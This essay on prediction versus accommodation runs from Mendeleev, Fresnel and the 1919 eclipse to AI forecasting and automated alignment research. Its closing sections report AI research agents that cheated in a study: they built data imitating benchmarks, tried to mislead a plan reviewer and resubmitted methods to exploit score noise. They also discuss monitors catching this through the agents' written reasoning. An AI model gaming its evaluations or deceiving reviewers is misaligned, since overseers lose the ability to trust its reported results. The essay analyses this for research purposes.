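Even if chemists became much more confident about germanium, counting elements is a bad way to measure what they had learned. The 62 known elements left open whether the gaps were missing elements or places where the pattern failed. Gallium was the first direct evidence that a gap could be a missing element, so it could reasonably raise confidence in the other gaps much more than one additional element among those already known would have.

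Scerri and Worrall reply that gallium would have supported the table just as well if de Boisbaudran had happened to find it in 1868. There is something to this, because a chemist can cover up any known element and try to work out its properties from its neighbors. Mendeleev did this for selenium by averaging the weights of the four elements around it:

(32 + 75 + 80 + 127.5) ÷ 4 ≈ 78.6

The measured weight was 79. This is the same procedure as leaving out one of the spring readings and predicting it from the others.

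But Mendeleev did not always follow his own rule. It gives an atomic weight of 70.9 for gallium, but he published "about 69" without explaining the change. His forecasts evidently drew on judgments he never wrote down. If he had already known gallium's weight, nobody could have been sure that it hadn't guided those judgments. Because he didn't know it, his success was evidence that his judgment was good, as we would expect from Maher's account of reliable methods.

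It is less clear that the success favored Mendeleev's table over older ideas. *The philosophical significance of Mendeleev's successful predictions* (Akeroyd, 2010) presents evidence that de Boisbaudran had predicted gallium, and the chemist Per Teodor Cleve had predicted scandium, using an older method that grouped similar elements in threes. If so, neither element was novel in Musgrave's sense, because a rival method also predicted it.

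### What persuaded the chemists

Brush read through chemistry journals and textbooks of the period, mostly American and British, and found that mentions of the periodic law rose sharply after the discovery of gallium. Lipton had written that sixty accommodations "paled next to two predictions", which would make each prediction worth more than thirty accommodations. Brush concluded that chemists gave more credit for predicting a new element than for fitting in a known one, "but not thirty-one times as much".

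Yet when Brush ranked chemists' reasons for accepting the law, he put the pattern among the known elements first, Mendeleev's corrections to accepted atomic weights second, and the new elements last. These findings are compatible, since even if each new element counted ten times as much as a known one, the three new ones together would count for less than the 62 known ones. But as Scerri and Worrall point out, if the known elements were the main reason for accepting the law, it is odd that chemists paid it little attention until gallium was discovered. Perhaps the discovery made chemists look at the table, and the pattern among the known elements then persuaded them.

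Scerri and Worrall use Brush's own counts against him:

| Published 1871–1890 | Mention the periodic law | Also mention the successful predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 197 | 65 |
| Textbooks | 76 | 43 |

They think any author persuaded by the predictions would surely have mentioned them. This is reasonable for the journals, but a textbook author may simply have been explaining how the known elements behave. More than half of these textbooks also singled out the successful predictions, even though these concerned at most three of some 65 elements. Their authors evidently found the predictions noteworthy, but may not have thought them especially good evidence.

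The corrected atomic weights are harder to classify. Chemists calculated an element's atomic weight by multiplying its combining weight, the amount that combines with one unit weight of hydrogen, by its valence. Valence is roughly the number of hydrogen atoms that one atom of the element can combine with. Beryllium's combining weight was about 4.6. Most chemists thought its valence was 3, which gives an atomic weight of about 14, but the table had no room for an element of that weight. Mendeleev proposed a valence of 2 and a weight of about 9. Chemists later confirmed this by studying a gas that contains beryllium, a method that did not depend on the table. Mendeleev also correctly doubled the accepted weight of uranium from 120 to 240.

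Scerri and Worrall find that these corrections impressed chemists as much as the new elements did, and they count this against the special importance of new discoveries. Schindler (2014), in *Novelty, coherence, and Mendeleev's periodic table*, counts the same reaction in favor of prediction, because nobody knew in advance whether the corrections would prove right. He cites Mendeleev's remark that the new weight of beryllium was as important for the periodic law as the discovery of scandium. Schindler seems right, because Mendeleev could not have built his table to fit measurements that nobody had made. The corrections are therefore predictions in both the temporal and the use-novel sense.

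### Argon and newtonium

Scerri and Worrall's best example of an accommodation that counted heavily is argon, a gas nobody had predicted before Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay announced it in 1895. They measured how fast sound travels through it and inferred that its atoms move singly, not in pairs as in oxygen or nitrogen. That implied an atomic weight of about 40, for which the periodic table had no gap.

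Chemists considered several ways to fit argon into the table. Rayleigh and Ramsay suggested that the gas might be a mixture of 93.3% of one element of weight 37 and 6.7% of another of weight 82, which averages 40. Mendeleev preferred to think it was nitrogen with its atoms joined in threes, which would weigh 42. The only reason to believe either idea was that it would save the table, and neither caught on. Ramsay's solution was to add a new column for argon, helium and other gases that hardly react with anything. Mendeleev accepted it and called it a "glorious confirmation" of his law.

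Scerri and Worrall argue that adding a new column to the periodic table could easily have failed, even though it looks like an adjustment made to fit the evidence. They reason that the weight of each new gas had to fall between those of its neighbors, and that the column had to leave the existing pattern intact. The column also implied an undiscovered gas with a weight of about 20, and in 1898 Ramsay and Morris Travers found neon.

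Argon itself did not fit as well as this suggests. Its measured weight was 39.9, but potassium, which comes after it in the table, weighs only 39.1. Mendeleev's table of 1904 lists argon as 38. (Chemists now order the elements by number of protons, which removes the difficulty.) Chemists gave the table credit for argon even though they had to change the table to include it and the fit was imperfect. This is good evidence that they did not follow the null support thesis. It is weaker evidence that they credited accommodation as much as prediction, because part of the new column's appeal may have come from neon.

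Accounts of Mendeleev's triumphs also tend to leave out his failures. Scerri and Worrall cite a list of nine other elements he predicted, of which chemists eventually found five. One of the four failures was newtonium, which he thought made up the aether. To estimate its atomic weight, he compared the weights of neighboring gases in the new column. Xenon is 1.56 times as heavy as krypton, krypton 2.15 times as heavy as argon, and argon about 9.5 times as heavy as helium. He extended the series and guessed that helium was 23.6 times as heavy as newtonium, which gave newtonium an atomic weight of 0.17. In 1904 he wrote that it seemed to him "impossible to deny" that elements lighter than hydrogen exist.

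With the three famous successes, that makes eight out of twelve. Mendeleev's forecasts worked best where he had already fitted many known elements. Gallium, scandium and germanium had known neighbors on several sides, while newtonium lay beyond the edge of the table. Lente (2019), in *Where Mendeleev was wrong*, traces most of the failures to Mendeleev's inability to place the rare earths, a group of very similar metals. The record supports Pulkkinen's (2018) argument in *The Value of Completeness* that for Mendeleev accommodation was a precondition for prediction, and so his success with gallium was not a good reason to trust him about the aether.

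### Fresnel's white spot

Mendeleev never stated his periodic law precisely, so chemists could not simply deduce a new element from it. Physics has clearer cases, in which a prediction was deduced from the theory. Fresnel entered his wave theory of light in a prize competition that the French Academy of Sciences judged in 1819. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, deduced from the theory that there should be a small bright spot at the center of the shadow of a round disc. This seemed absurd, but an experiment confirmed it.

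Poisson's spot is one of the most famous predictions in science, and Fresnel hadn't noticed that his theory implied it. Worrall studied the Academy's reports, and Schindler says he found no sign that the judges gave the spot more weight than Fresnel's account of the bands beside a straight edge, which physicists had known about for decades. If anything, the judges emphasized the straight edge more.

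Schindler, who defends a form of predictivism, accepts this reading. Hitchcock and Sober can accept it too, because the judges could see that Fresnel had not overfitted his data. His theory had only one adjustable parameter, the wavelength of the light. A strong predictivist, however, would have to say that the judges undervalued the spot.

### The 1919 eclipse

General relativity implies that starlight passing close to the sun bends by 1.75 seconds of arc. In May 1919, British astronomers photographed stars near the sun during a total eclipse, from Sobral in Brazil and the island of Príncipe off West Africa. They announced that Einstein was right, and he became famous around the world.

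*Why was Relativity Accepted?* (Brush 1999) reports that the eclipse measurement of the bending of starlight attracted great public attention and forced physicists to take general relativity seriously. But Brush found that when theoretical physicists gave their reasons for accepting the theory, they also treated Mercury's orbit as strong evidence and gave the eclipse result no more weight. In an article for the American Physical Society, he adds that astronomers also relied on a second measurement of the bending and on a shift in the light of Sirius B. Most astronomers had accepted the theory by 1930.

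Something similar may have happened with gallium, where a dramatic success drew attention to a theory that scientists then judged on all the evidence. Attention matters because scientists can't weigh the evidence for a theory they have ignored, but it doesn't make the theory more probable.

The eclipse result counted as a prediction partly because of luck. Physics Today's *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse* notes that bad weather and the First World War had foiled several earlier attempts to measure the bending of starlight, and that Einstein changed his prediction in 1916. If an earlier expedition had succeeded, it would have contradicted his old figure, and his new one might have looked like an attempt to fit the result, even though general relativity and the bending itself would have been the same.

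The astronomers also had to decide which photographs to trust. Each of the two expeditions produced a result that supported Einstein, but a second result from Sobral seemed to refute him. They discarded it, arguing that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror in the instrument.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a dispute between Mayo and Hudson over this decision. The astronomers devised their hypothesis about the mirror to explain a result they already had, so it was an accommodation. Mayo thinks it was nevertheless well supported, because it had passed a severe test. Hudson replied that historical evidence shows there were legitimate reasons to doubt it. He thinks the case supports his view that a hypothesis built to fit the evidence is suspect until someone shows otherwise. Mayo answered that the third result was still suspect, so the astronomers were right to discard it.

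Mayo's answer defends the decision but not her original claim, because a result can be too doubtful to use even if nobody has established what went wrong. It also leaves open whether the astronomers would have looked as hard for a fault if the third result had agreed with Einstein. They knew what figure he had predicted, which is what worries Dellsén. The measurements of Mercury's orbit predated his theory and so don't raise this worry, and physicists had good reason not to rank them below the eclipse results.

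### Would success be a miracle?

Scientific realists believe that the well-established theories of mature sciences are at least roughly true. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that realism is the only view that does not make the success of science a miracle. But it is no miracle when a theory fits the facts it was built to fit. Musgrave therefore defended a version of the argument that counts only novel successes. If a theory keeps making correct novel predictions, and no rival does as well, its being roughly true would explain successes that would otherwise be an extraordinary coincidence.

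Whewell had argued in much the same way, but the argument leaves out how few of the theories scientists propose may be true. Suppose they propose 1,000 theories, of which 10 are roughly true. All 10 correctly predict some surprising result, and so do 2% of the 990 false ones, or about 20. About two-thirds of the successful theories are then false, even though few false theories succeed. If only 1 false theory in 1,000 succeeded, about 10 of the 11 successful theories would be true. We can therefore be confident that a successful theory is true only if success is a good deal rarer among false theories than true theories are among all those proposed.

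Another difficulty arises if two incompatible theories predict the same result, because they can't both be true. Leplin therefore counts a result as novel for a theory only if no other theory available at the time gave a good reason to expect it. Critics object that a rival predicting the same result would threaten the argument just as much if it were proposed later. Some opponents of realism also argue that if a theory needs novel successes before we should believe it, then we shouldn't believe realism, which has none.

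### False theories that predicted well

Many scientific theories were successful in their day and later proved false, and Laudan argued in 1981 that we should expect the same of ours. Realists answered that most of those theories had no novel successes. Their critics then looked for false theories with novel successes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia lists three examples.

Ptolemy's astronomy is one, since the epicycle that makes Mars move backward also correctly implies that Mars is brightest then.

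In the second example, Johannes Kepler's *Mysterium Cosmographicum* of 1596, Kepler spaced the planets by fitting the five regular solids between their spheres, and held that a power in the sun pushes the planets around. He later inferred from this power that the sun must rotate. Observers of sunspots soon found that the sun does rotate, but the power Kepler described does not exist.

The third is the discovery of Neptune. Le Verrier and the English astronomer John Couch Adams both started from a numerical rule, now called Bode's law, which put the unseen planet at about 38 times the earth's distance from the sun. Neptune's actual distance is about 30 times the earth's. Their calculated orbits were wrong in other ways, but the errors partly canceled out during the years when Neptune was pulling hardest on Uranus, so Le Verrier's calculation still pointed to nearly the right part of the sky.

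Realists reply that a false theory can contain true parts, and that only the parts that produced the success need to be true. This works well for Neptune. Astronomers found the planet using Newton's law of gravitation and the idea that something beyond Uranus was pulling on it. The wrong distance they assumed was a convenient starting point. The reply is also plausible for Ptolemy, because his prediction depended on Mars being closest to the earth when it moves backward, which is true and also holds in Copernicus's theory. The same goes for Fresnel's theory, since physicists gave up the aether but kept much of his mathematics.

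Kepler is a harder case, because he derived the sun's rotation from a power that does not exist. A realist could say that the true part was only the vague idea that the sun controls the planets' motion, but that idea does not by itself imply that the sun rotates. Kepler may also have been lucky. Predicting that the sun rotates was much less risky than predicting Neptune's place in the sky, because there were only two possibilities.

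The more general problem with the realist reply is that it is easiest to apply with hindsight. We can identify the true parts of Ptolemy's theory because we have a better theory to compare it with. If realists credit each success to whatever later scientists kept, no case could count against their view. They can avoid this by asking which assumptions a prediction needed, as someone could have done for the prediction of Neptune in 1846. But this isn't always possible, and the philosopher Leconte concludes that predictive success shows only that some part of a theory is true. That isn't enough for anyone who wants to use the theory for something new, because they need to know which part.

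### How much case histories can settle

A single clear case can refute a sweeping claim. The straight-edge bands, Mercury's orbit and argon show that scientists have given real weight to evidence that was already known. Kepler's rotating sun shows that a false assumption can lead to a true and surprising prediction. But most predictivists now make more moderate claims about what tends to happen or what prediction indicates, and these are much harder to test with a few examples.

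One reason is that philosophers choose cases because they are famous, and a theory often becomes famous through a striking success. To judge how reliable a guide prediction is, we would need to know how many false theories also made risky predictions and what share of those predictions came true. We can't work out from the three examples above whether that share is closer to 2% or 0.1%.

The records can also be interpreted in several ways. Scerri and Worrall drew different conclusions from Brush using the same articles and textbooks, and Barnes finds four distinct kinds of weak predictivism in the chemists' reactions to Mendeleev. Brush acknowledges that the reasons scientists give in print may not be the ones that persuaded them, and he treats published work as only a first approximation to what a community thought.

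We could know exactly what persuaded chemists and still not know whether they were right to be persuaded. Their judgment deserves some respect, since they knew the subject and much of what they came to believe about the elements was correct. But historians can't test whether chemists would have trusted Mendeleev less if gallium had already been known when he drew up his table. Psychologists could come closer to such a test by giving scientists the same theory and data and telling only some of them that the theory came first.

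## Whether an AI system's successes count as predictions

It is often harder to tell whether an AI system predicted a result than whether Mendeleev did, even though historians can't rerun Mendeleev's career and researchers could, in principle, train an AI system both with and without the result in its training data. The vocabulary of machine learning adds to the confusion.

Machine learning researchers call any output of a model a prediction. If a network correctly labels a photograph of a cat, they call the label a prediction even if the network was trained on that photograph. Philosophers would call a correct label for a training photograph an accommodation. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) conclude in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* that most of a model's correct outputs lean towards accommodation.

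### One network and two hospitals

Pizzochero and Ratti trained a network to recognize breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, using small images of tissue from one Dutch hospital. They then tested it on slides from the same hospital that they had left out of training, and on 34,904 images from a second hospital, which prepares and stains its tissue differently.

They measured its success by the AUC, or area under the curve. The AUC is the chance that the network gives a higher probability of cancer to a randomly chosen image with cancer than to a randomly chosen image without it. A network that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. This one scored 0.98 at the first hospital and 0.94 at the second.

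Pizzochero and Ratti don't count the network's correct labels as pure predictions, even though it had seen none of the test images, because they think training selects a network to fit the patterns in the images, not the individual images. A new slide from the first hospital has the same cancer and staining patterns as the training slides, so they count a correct label for it as pure accommodation. An image from the second hospital shares only the cancer patterns, so they count a correct label for it as a mixture of prediction and accommodation. A pure prediction would need an image that shared no patterns with the training data, and the network could label such an image correctly only by luck.

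They propose a prediction score to place each output between these extremes. The network converts every image into a list of 512 numbers, and images that it treats alike get similar lists. The score is the average distance between a new image's list and those of the nearest training images. It runs from 0, when the lists are identical, to 1, when they are as different as possible. When calculated from the ten nearest training images, the median score at the second hospital was 0.11 for images the network labeled correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. Even among correctly labeled images, the network was less confident when the score was higher.

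Pizzochero and Ratti found a similar pattern in ESM-2, a much larger model that researchers at Meta trained on protein sequences from 2021 or earlier. They took 300 proteins that entered a database in 2026, hid 15% of the amino acids in each, and had the model predict them. The median score of the 5,583 correct answers was 0.17. The entries were temporally novel, but most new entries are related to older ones, so the model had probably trained on similar proteins.

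### Whether shared patterns make a success an accommodation

This criterion counts too much as accommodation. The student with the spring fitted a straight line to five readings, and the line forecast the sixth well because the sixth followed the same pattern. She had not used the sixth reading to fit the line, and it could have shown that the line was wrong, as it did with the wavy curve. Similarly, a network that had only memorized its training images would have done badly on new slides. If every success that rests on a pattern in earlier data is an accommodation, nobody who learns from experience can predict anything except by luck.

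Pizzochero and Ratti consider whether their view would also turn the predictions of physics into accommodations. The bending of starlight depends on features of gravity already present in data available to Einstein. But Einstein also relied on principles that did not come from those data, such as the equivalence principle, the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects within a small region. Part of what general relativity implies about starlight comes from these principles. A network starts with no such principles about its subject, so almost everything it gets right comes from its training data.

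Relativity and a network do differ in this way, but the criterion still fails, because it would make Mendeleev's most famous prediction, gallium, largely an accommodation. He found the pattern in the known elements, and gallium fitted it, but he had no deeper principle to explain why chemical properties recur.

The prediction score is also weaker evidence than it seems. If new slides from the first hospital produce pure accommodations, they should score clearly lower than images from the second. Yet the median for correct labels was 0.10 at both hospitals when Pizzochero and Ratti compared each image with only the nearest training image, and 0.18 and 0.19 when they used the nearest thousand. They take this as further evidence that the successes at the second hospital were mostly accommodations, but it may only show that the score can't distinguish predictions from accommodations. The score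 measures how differently the network represents new images and training images, and a network that had learned to recognize cancer should ignore differences in staining.

Pizzochero and Ratti are right that the two tests differ in value. A network could do well at the first hospital by relying on a quirk of that hospital's slides that happens to accompany cancer, just as the student's readings would agree with one another even if her ruler were too short. Success at the second hospital makes this explanation less likely. They conclude that a network earns trust by succeeding when conditions change, not by predicting or accommodating as such. We can accept this and still call both successes predictions, though the second test was more severe.

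### When an AI system writes a theory

Besides labeling images, an AI system can write a theory in words. People can read the theory, work out what it implies, and test it in conditions unlike any in the system's training data. The theory may also rest on general principles, as relativity does, so Pizzochero and Ratti's reason for denying that networks make pure predictions may not apply to it. Whether the theory's successes count as predictions depends on whether the system used the evidence to build it. The system could have learned the evidence from its training text, retrieved it while working, or inferred it from material that people wrote later.

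Google's Co-Scientist, a system of language models that proposes hypotheses, shows how hard it can be to rule out that an AI system already had access to a result it appears to predict. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years finding out that certain pieces of DNA that help spread antibiotic resistance move between species of bacteria by taking tails from various viruses. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), this result was unpublished when Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, which returned five ranked explanations within two days, with his team's own ranked first. He asked Google whether the system had had access to his computer, and Google said it had not.

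The result was therefore probably not in the training text. But Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the system received the team's research question, introduction and list of references. It also had the team's 2023 paper showing that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, although the team thought at the time that the viruses had to be infecting the same cell. Penadés later said that everything the system needed had already been published in separate pieces. The developers' paper, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describes what the system had as "only minimal background information".

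The hypothesis accommodated the finding from 2023, but it still predicted the unpublished experiments, since the system did not use them. It is less clear how much the question helped, because the researchers knew the answer when they chose what to tell the system and may have pointed it towards that answer. They had a practical reason to ask about something they had already solved. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* explains that checking an answer to an open question could have taken years.

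### Used or needed

Historians can search Einstein's letters and notebooks for the evidence he used. An AI system's training adjusts billions of numbers slightly in response to each passage of text, so in a weak sense the system has used everything it was trained on. Usually nobody can trace a sentence of its theory back to a particular experiment. Asking the system does not settle the matter, because language models cannot reliably judge whether their knowledge dates from before or after a given time, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026). If we followed Douglas and Magnus's suggestion and treated every doubtful case as an accommodation, almost no published evidence could count as predicted by an AI author.

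Hiding the source of the evidence only sometimes keeps a model from relying on memory. In a small test, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a language model five pairs of rival explanations, three of them from the history of science, and asked which one in each pair reinterpreted the evidence. The model was right 87% of the time when the pairs carried their usual names and 48% of the time when they did not, which is no better than chance, so it seems to have relied on remembering the episodes when it had the names. Even without the names, though, it chose relativity over Lorentz's theory every time, because a formula in the problem is recognizable whatever its symbols are called.

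Worrall's question, whether anyone would need the evidence to build the theory, is easier to answer because it doesn't depend on what the author remembers or what was in the training text. Suppose an AI-written theory says that AI agents cheat more often on longer tasks, and that cheating becomes common once a task takes four hours. If the theory's premises imply the trend, nobody needed earlier observations of it to build the theory, and those observations can support the premises. But if nothing in the premises implies the four-hour figure, the author needed an experiment to set it, and that experiment gives the premises little or no support.

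It is harder to tell whether an AI system chose its premises because they led to a trend already in its training data. One test is to remove the datum and see whether the system still arrives at the theory. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model whose training text stops in 1913, before general relativity. The researchers check for leaks by asking the model about later events, which it should be unable to recall. If such a model worked out general relativity from what physicists knew in 1913, it would show that the theory could be reached without the 1919 eclipse results. Failure would show very little, since a more capable model might succeed.

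Training a new model for every datum would be expensive, so *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes making an existing model forget a result, along with every paraphrase of it and every intermediate step that leads to it. The model would then have to derive the result again from permitted starting points. Current unlearning methods are not good enough for this. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) used one set of questions to train a model to forget claims from computer science papers. Its accuracy on those questions fell from 94% to 58%, but its accuracy on differently worded questions about the same claims fell only from 89% to 88%. In another experiment, the model did much worse on both sets, but its score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 65% to 47%.

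### Why tests on past events leak

Developers often test forecasting systems on events that have already happened, while trying to limit the system to information from before the event. This is much faster than waiting for new events, but the answers can leak. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that sometimes the question reveals the answer. Suppose a system knows that it is taking a test in 2025 and that the testers use only questions with known answers. If they ask whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100, the answer must be no, because a yes could not be known until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Paleka and colleagues found a similar flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one set and at least 10% in another.

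Search engines leak information about later events in subtler ways. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic. The training cutoff dates that developers give are not guarantees either, because further training can add later material.

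El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured the problem on 393 forecasting questions. Even with Google's date filter on, searches for 71% of the questions returned at least one page containing major information from after the cutoff date, and searches for 41% returned at least one page that gave the answer outright. For example, a 2016 article about North Korean missiles had a list of related stories beside it that mentioned a launch in December 2023. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 answered a question about whether there would be a war by 2024, because it included none.

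They then had a language model forecast 93 questions for which the search had found the answer. They graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.24 with pages that contained no later information and 0.11 with pages that leaked strongly, so nearly all of its apparent skill on these questions came from the leaks.

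Some researchers instruct the model to ignore such clues. The prompt in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) tells a model forecasting an experiment not to infer anything from the possibility that the experiment has already taken place. But *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* reports that such instructions fail because the model can't identify which knowledge to set aside.

A result that does not exist yet can't be in the training text or on a web page, and nobody can choose the question because of how it turned out. Paleka and colleagues therefore call forecasts of unresolved questions the gold standard. The main drawback is the wait, which can last years for world events but only hours or days for many AI experiments.

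### Forecasting the results of AI experiments

Several groups have tested whether language models can forecast such experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) described two research ideas to a model and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Ordinary models did no better than chance. After the researchers trained a model on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers, it picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. On 45 pairs of ideas about language models, it scored 64.4%, while panels of five experts, voting by majority, scored 48.9%.

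The papers behind those pairs were already public, so Wen and colleagues also tried 33 pairs with results that had never appeared online. The system got 21 right, or 63.6%. Someone guessing at random would do at least that well about 8% of the time, which makes this the least conclusive of their tests, though it was the cleanest. The drop from 77% on the main test does not show that answers had leaked into it, because the system scored about the same on the 45 published pairs as on the 33 unpublished ones.

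More recent tests use stronger models and newly run experiments. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, collected 288 proposed changes to machine learning programs and measured the effect of each. The best of five models, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly forecast 82% of the time whether a change would help or hurt, without special training for the task. Its forecasts accounted for about half of the variation in the results, but it underestimated large effects. The results were new, but the tasks came from old public competitions, so the models may have read a great deal about what works on them.

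In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) avoided this by writing their own tasks and keeping them private. They asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier experiments in the same series. The best models' average error is about halfway between the error from always repeating the last score and the error that random variation between runs makes unavoidable.

These forecasts depend partly on data from similar experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model rank proposed changes by how much they would help, then compared its ranking with the measured one. The average correlation was 0.51 without past records and 0.77 with records from the same research setting, where 1 would be a perfect match. Records from other settings also helped, but less.

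Pizzochero and Ratti would presumably see this as a sign of accommodation. But the model did more than copy the most similar cases. In one example, a simple statistical method forecast that a variant of a training technique would help, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. Even without the records, the model forecast that the variant would hurt, and it was almost exactly right about how much. The system in question already used a version of the technique, so there was less to gain.

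These tests all measure how well a model forecasts, and none tests a theory the model has written. A model could write a false theory and still forecast experiments well from its knowledge of similar experiments. A correct forecast counts as a prediction of the theory only if someone can derive it from the theory.

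## How far correct forecasts should raise trust in alignment theories written by AI

AI systems now do some alignment research on their own. So far they have mostly searched for training methods that make a model behave better, which is a different task from writing a theory of why models behave as they do.

### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents, all running on the model Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for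 about half an hour, and submitted the result for scoring. It then read the other agents' findings and tried again.

Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and perfect performance. An automatic check disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On deception they closed 85% on average, while methods from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors the agents, because they made more than 150 attempts, while the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their methods after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of 150 noisy scores tends to be too high.

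The agents adjusted their methods until these benchmark scores rose, so a high score is an accommodation. Chen and colleagues therefore kept one more benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. The leading method did better than the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. When the agents optimized for only one benchmark instead of several, their gains did not generalize.

Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, so they needed a fresh test for the methods they chose. They ran Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations that might provoke bad behavior and another grades the conversation. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every failure, and the methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

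An earlier experiment had less consistent results. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine agents that looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it could. The agents reached 0.97 on chat tasks, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers. The agents' best method then scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding. Their second-best scored 0.75 on math but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its commercial models, it found no statistically significant improvement.

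### From a method to a theory

A score can show that a method worked without showing why. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. This may have taught the model to stand by what it has reason to believe, or it may only have taught it to resist one recognizable kind of pressure, such as a user who suggests a wrong answer in the question. Either would raise scores on benchmarks that apply that pressure.

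Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the online version of the study, lists the hidden benchmarks, including one for sycophancy in which the user pushes back over several messages. The leading method's success on that benchmark is some evidence for the broader explanation, but it would have been better evidence if an agent had used the explanation to predict it. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper covering the method's motivation, data and training settings. The system froze the paper so that nobody could revise it once the results came in, but its listed contents did not include a forecast of what the method would do elsewhere.

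*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates running experiments and improving particular systems from conceptual research, which tries to work out what alignment researchers should aim for and how to measure it. Much of writing an alignment theory is conceptual research, which Cotton-Barratt expects to be harder to automate because there is no verifiable sign of progress. Similarly, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith thinks that people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science but a much weaker one in fields like philosophy and futurism, where experiments can't settle a question.

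Correct forecasts could provide part of the evidence of progress that alignment research lacks. If a theory implies what an experiment will show, people who disagree about the theory can still agree on whether its prediction was correct. But the small models in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) picked the better of two research ideas 77% of the time without stating any theory. Someone therefore has to check that the forecast comes from the theory.

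One way to check whether an AI's correct forecasts came from its theory is to give the theory to a second model and see whether that model forecasts better with it than without it. If it doesn't, the first model's successes probably came from its general knowledge of experiments. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) propose a similar test for large bodies of research. They would have an AI agent condense the research into a few new results, then score those results by how well another agent could use them to predict the original conclusions.

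### What a record of forecasts can show

If the forecasts do follow from the theories, Maher's argument applies, and a record of successes is evidence that the author has a reliable way of producing theories. Howson and Franklin object that a scientist produces too few theories to have a measurable success rate, but this objection is weaker for an AI system, which could write hundreds in a week. Researchers can also run the same version of the system again.

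An AI's forecasts may be much more accurate on some subjects than on others. When Bansal and colleagues asked models to forecast the effects of changes to machine learning programs, the best model's forecasts accounted for 94% of the variation in results for detecting toxic comments, but only 39% for identifying dog breeds. An AI that has forecast well on sycophancy may therefore deserve much less trust when it writes about deception.

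Bansal and colleagues also checked whether models were too optimistic about their own ideas, and found no sign of it. This is mildly reassuring, but those models had no obvious reason to favor their own ideas, whereas an AI whose theory will be used only if its forecasts succeed might have one.

On White's and Barnes's accounts, a record of correct forecasts should matter most to people who cannot assess the theory themselves. This situation may become common. Bowkis and colleagues expect that aligning systems much smarter than people could require arguments people cannot follow, and Anthropic warns that automated research might turn into an "alien science". But someone who cannot follow a theory also cannot work out what it implies. She has to rely on the model that wrote the theory to tell her that a forecast follows from it, so a correct forecast gives her more reason to trust the model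 than the theory. A second model could derive the forecasts for her, but it may make the same mistakes if it resembles the first.

Hitchcock and Sober's concern about overfitting applies especially to an AI author, which could write a theory complicated enough to fit everything it has read about how models behave. Something similar may happen during automated research. In Chen and colleagues' study, the agents' methods grew more complex over time, as rated by another model, and their scores rose too. But among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed. A theory that its author revises after every result could become more complex in the same way, and forecasts of new experiments would help show whether the additions had improved it.

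Dellsén's argument bears on who runs those experiments. Claude models did nearly everything in Chen and colleagues' study. They wrote the methods, approved the code and looked for cheating, and in the Petri tests they held the conversations and graded them. Their monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In ten cases the agent had built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. The study reported no methods from these 39 attempts. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. If an AI author hid its plans better and also produced the data for testing its theories, a run of successes would be much weaker evidence.

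### Counting the discarded theories

In 26 of the study's 39 cases of cheating, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that random variation would raise its score. Someone who saw only the highest score would not know how many tries it took. Likewise, readers who see only the most successful theory may not know how many others were tried, even if nobody cheated.

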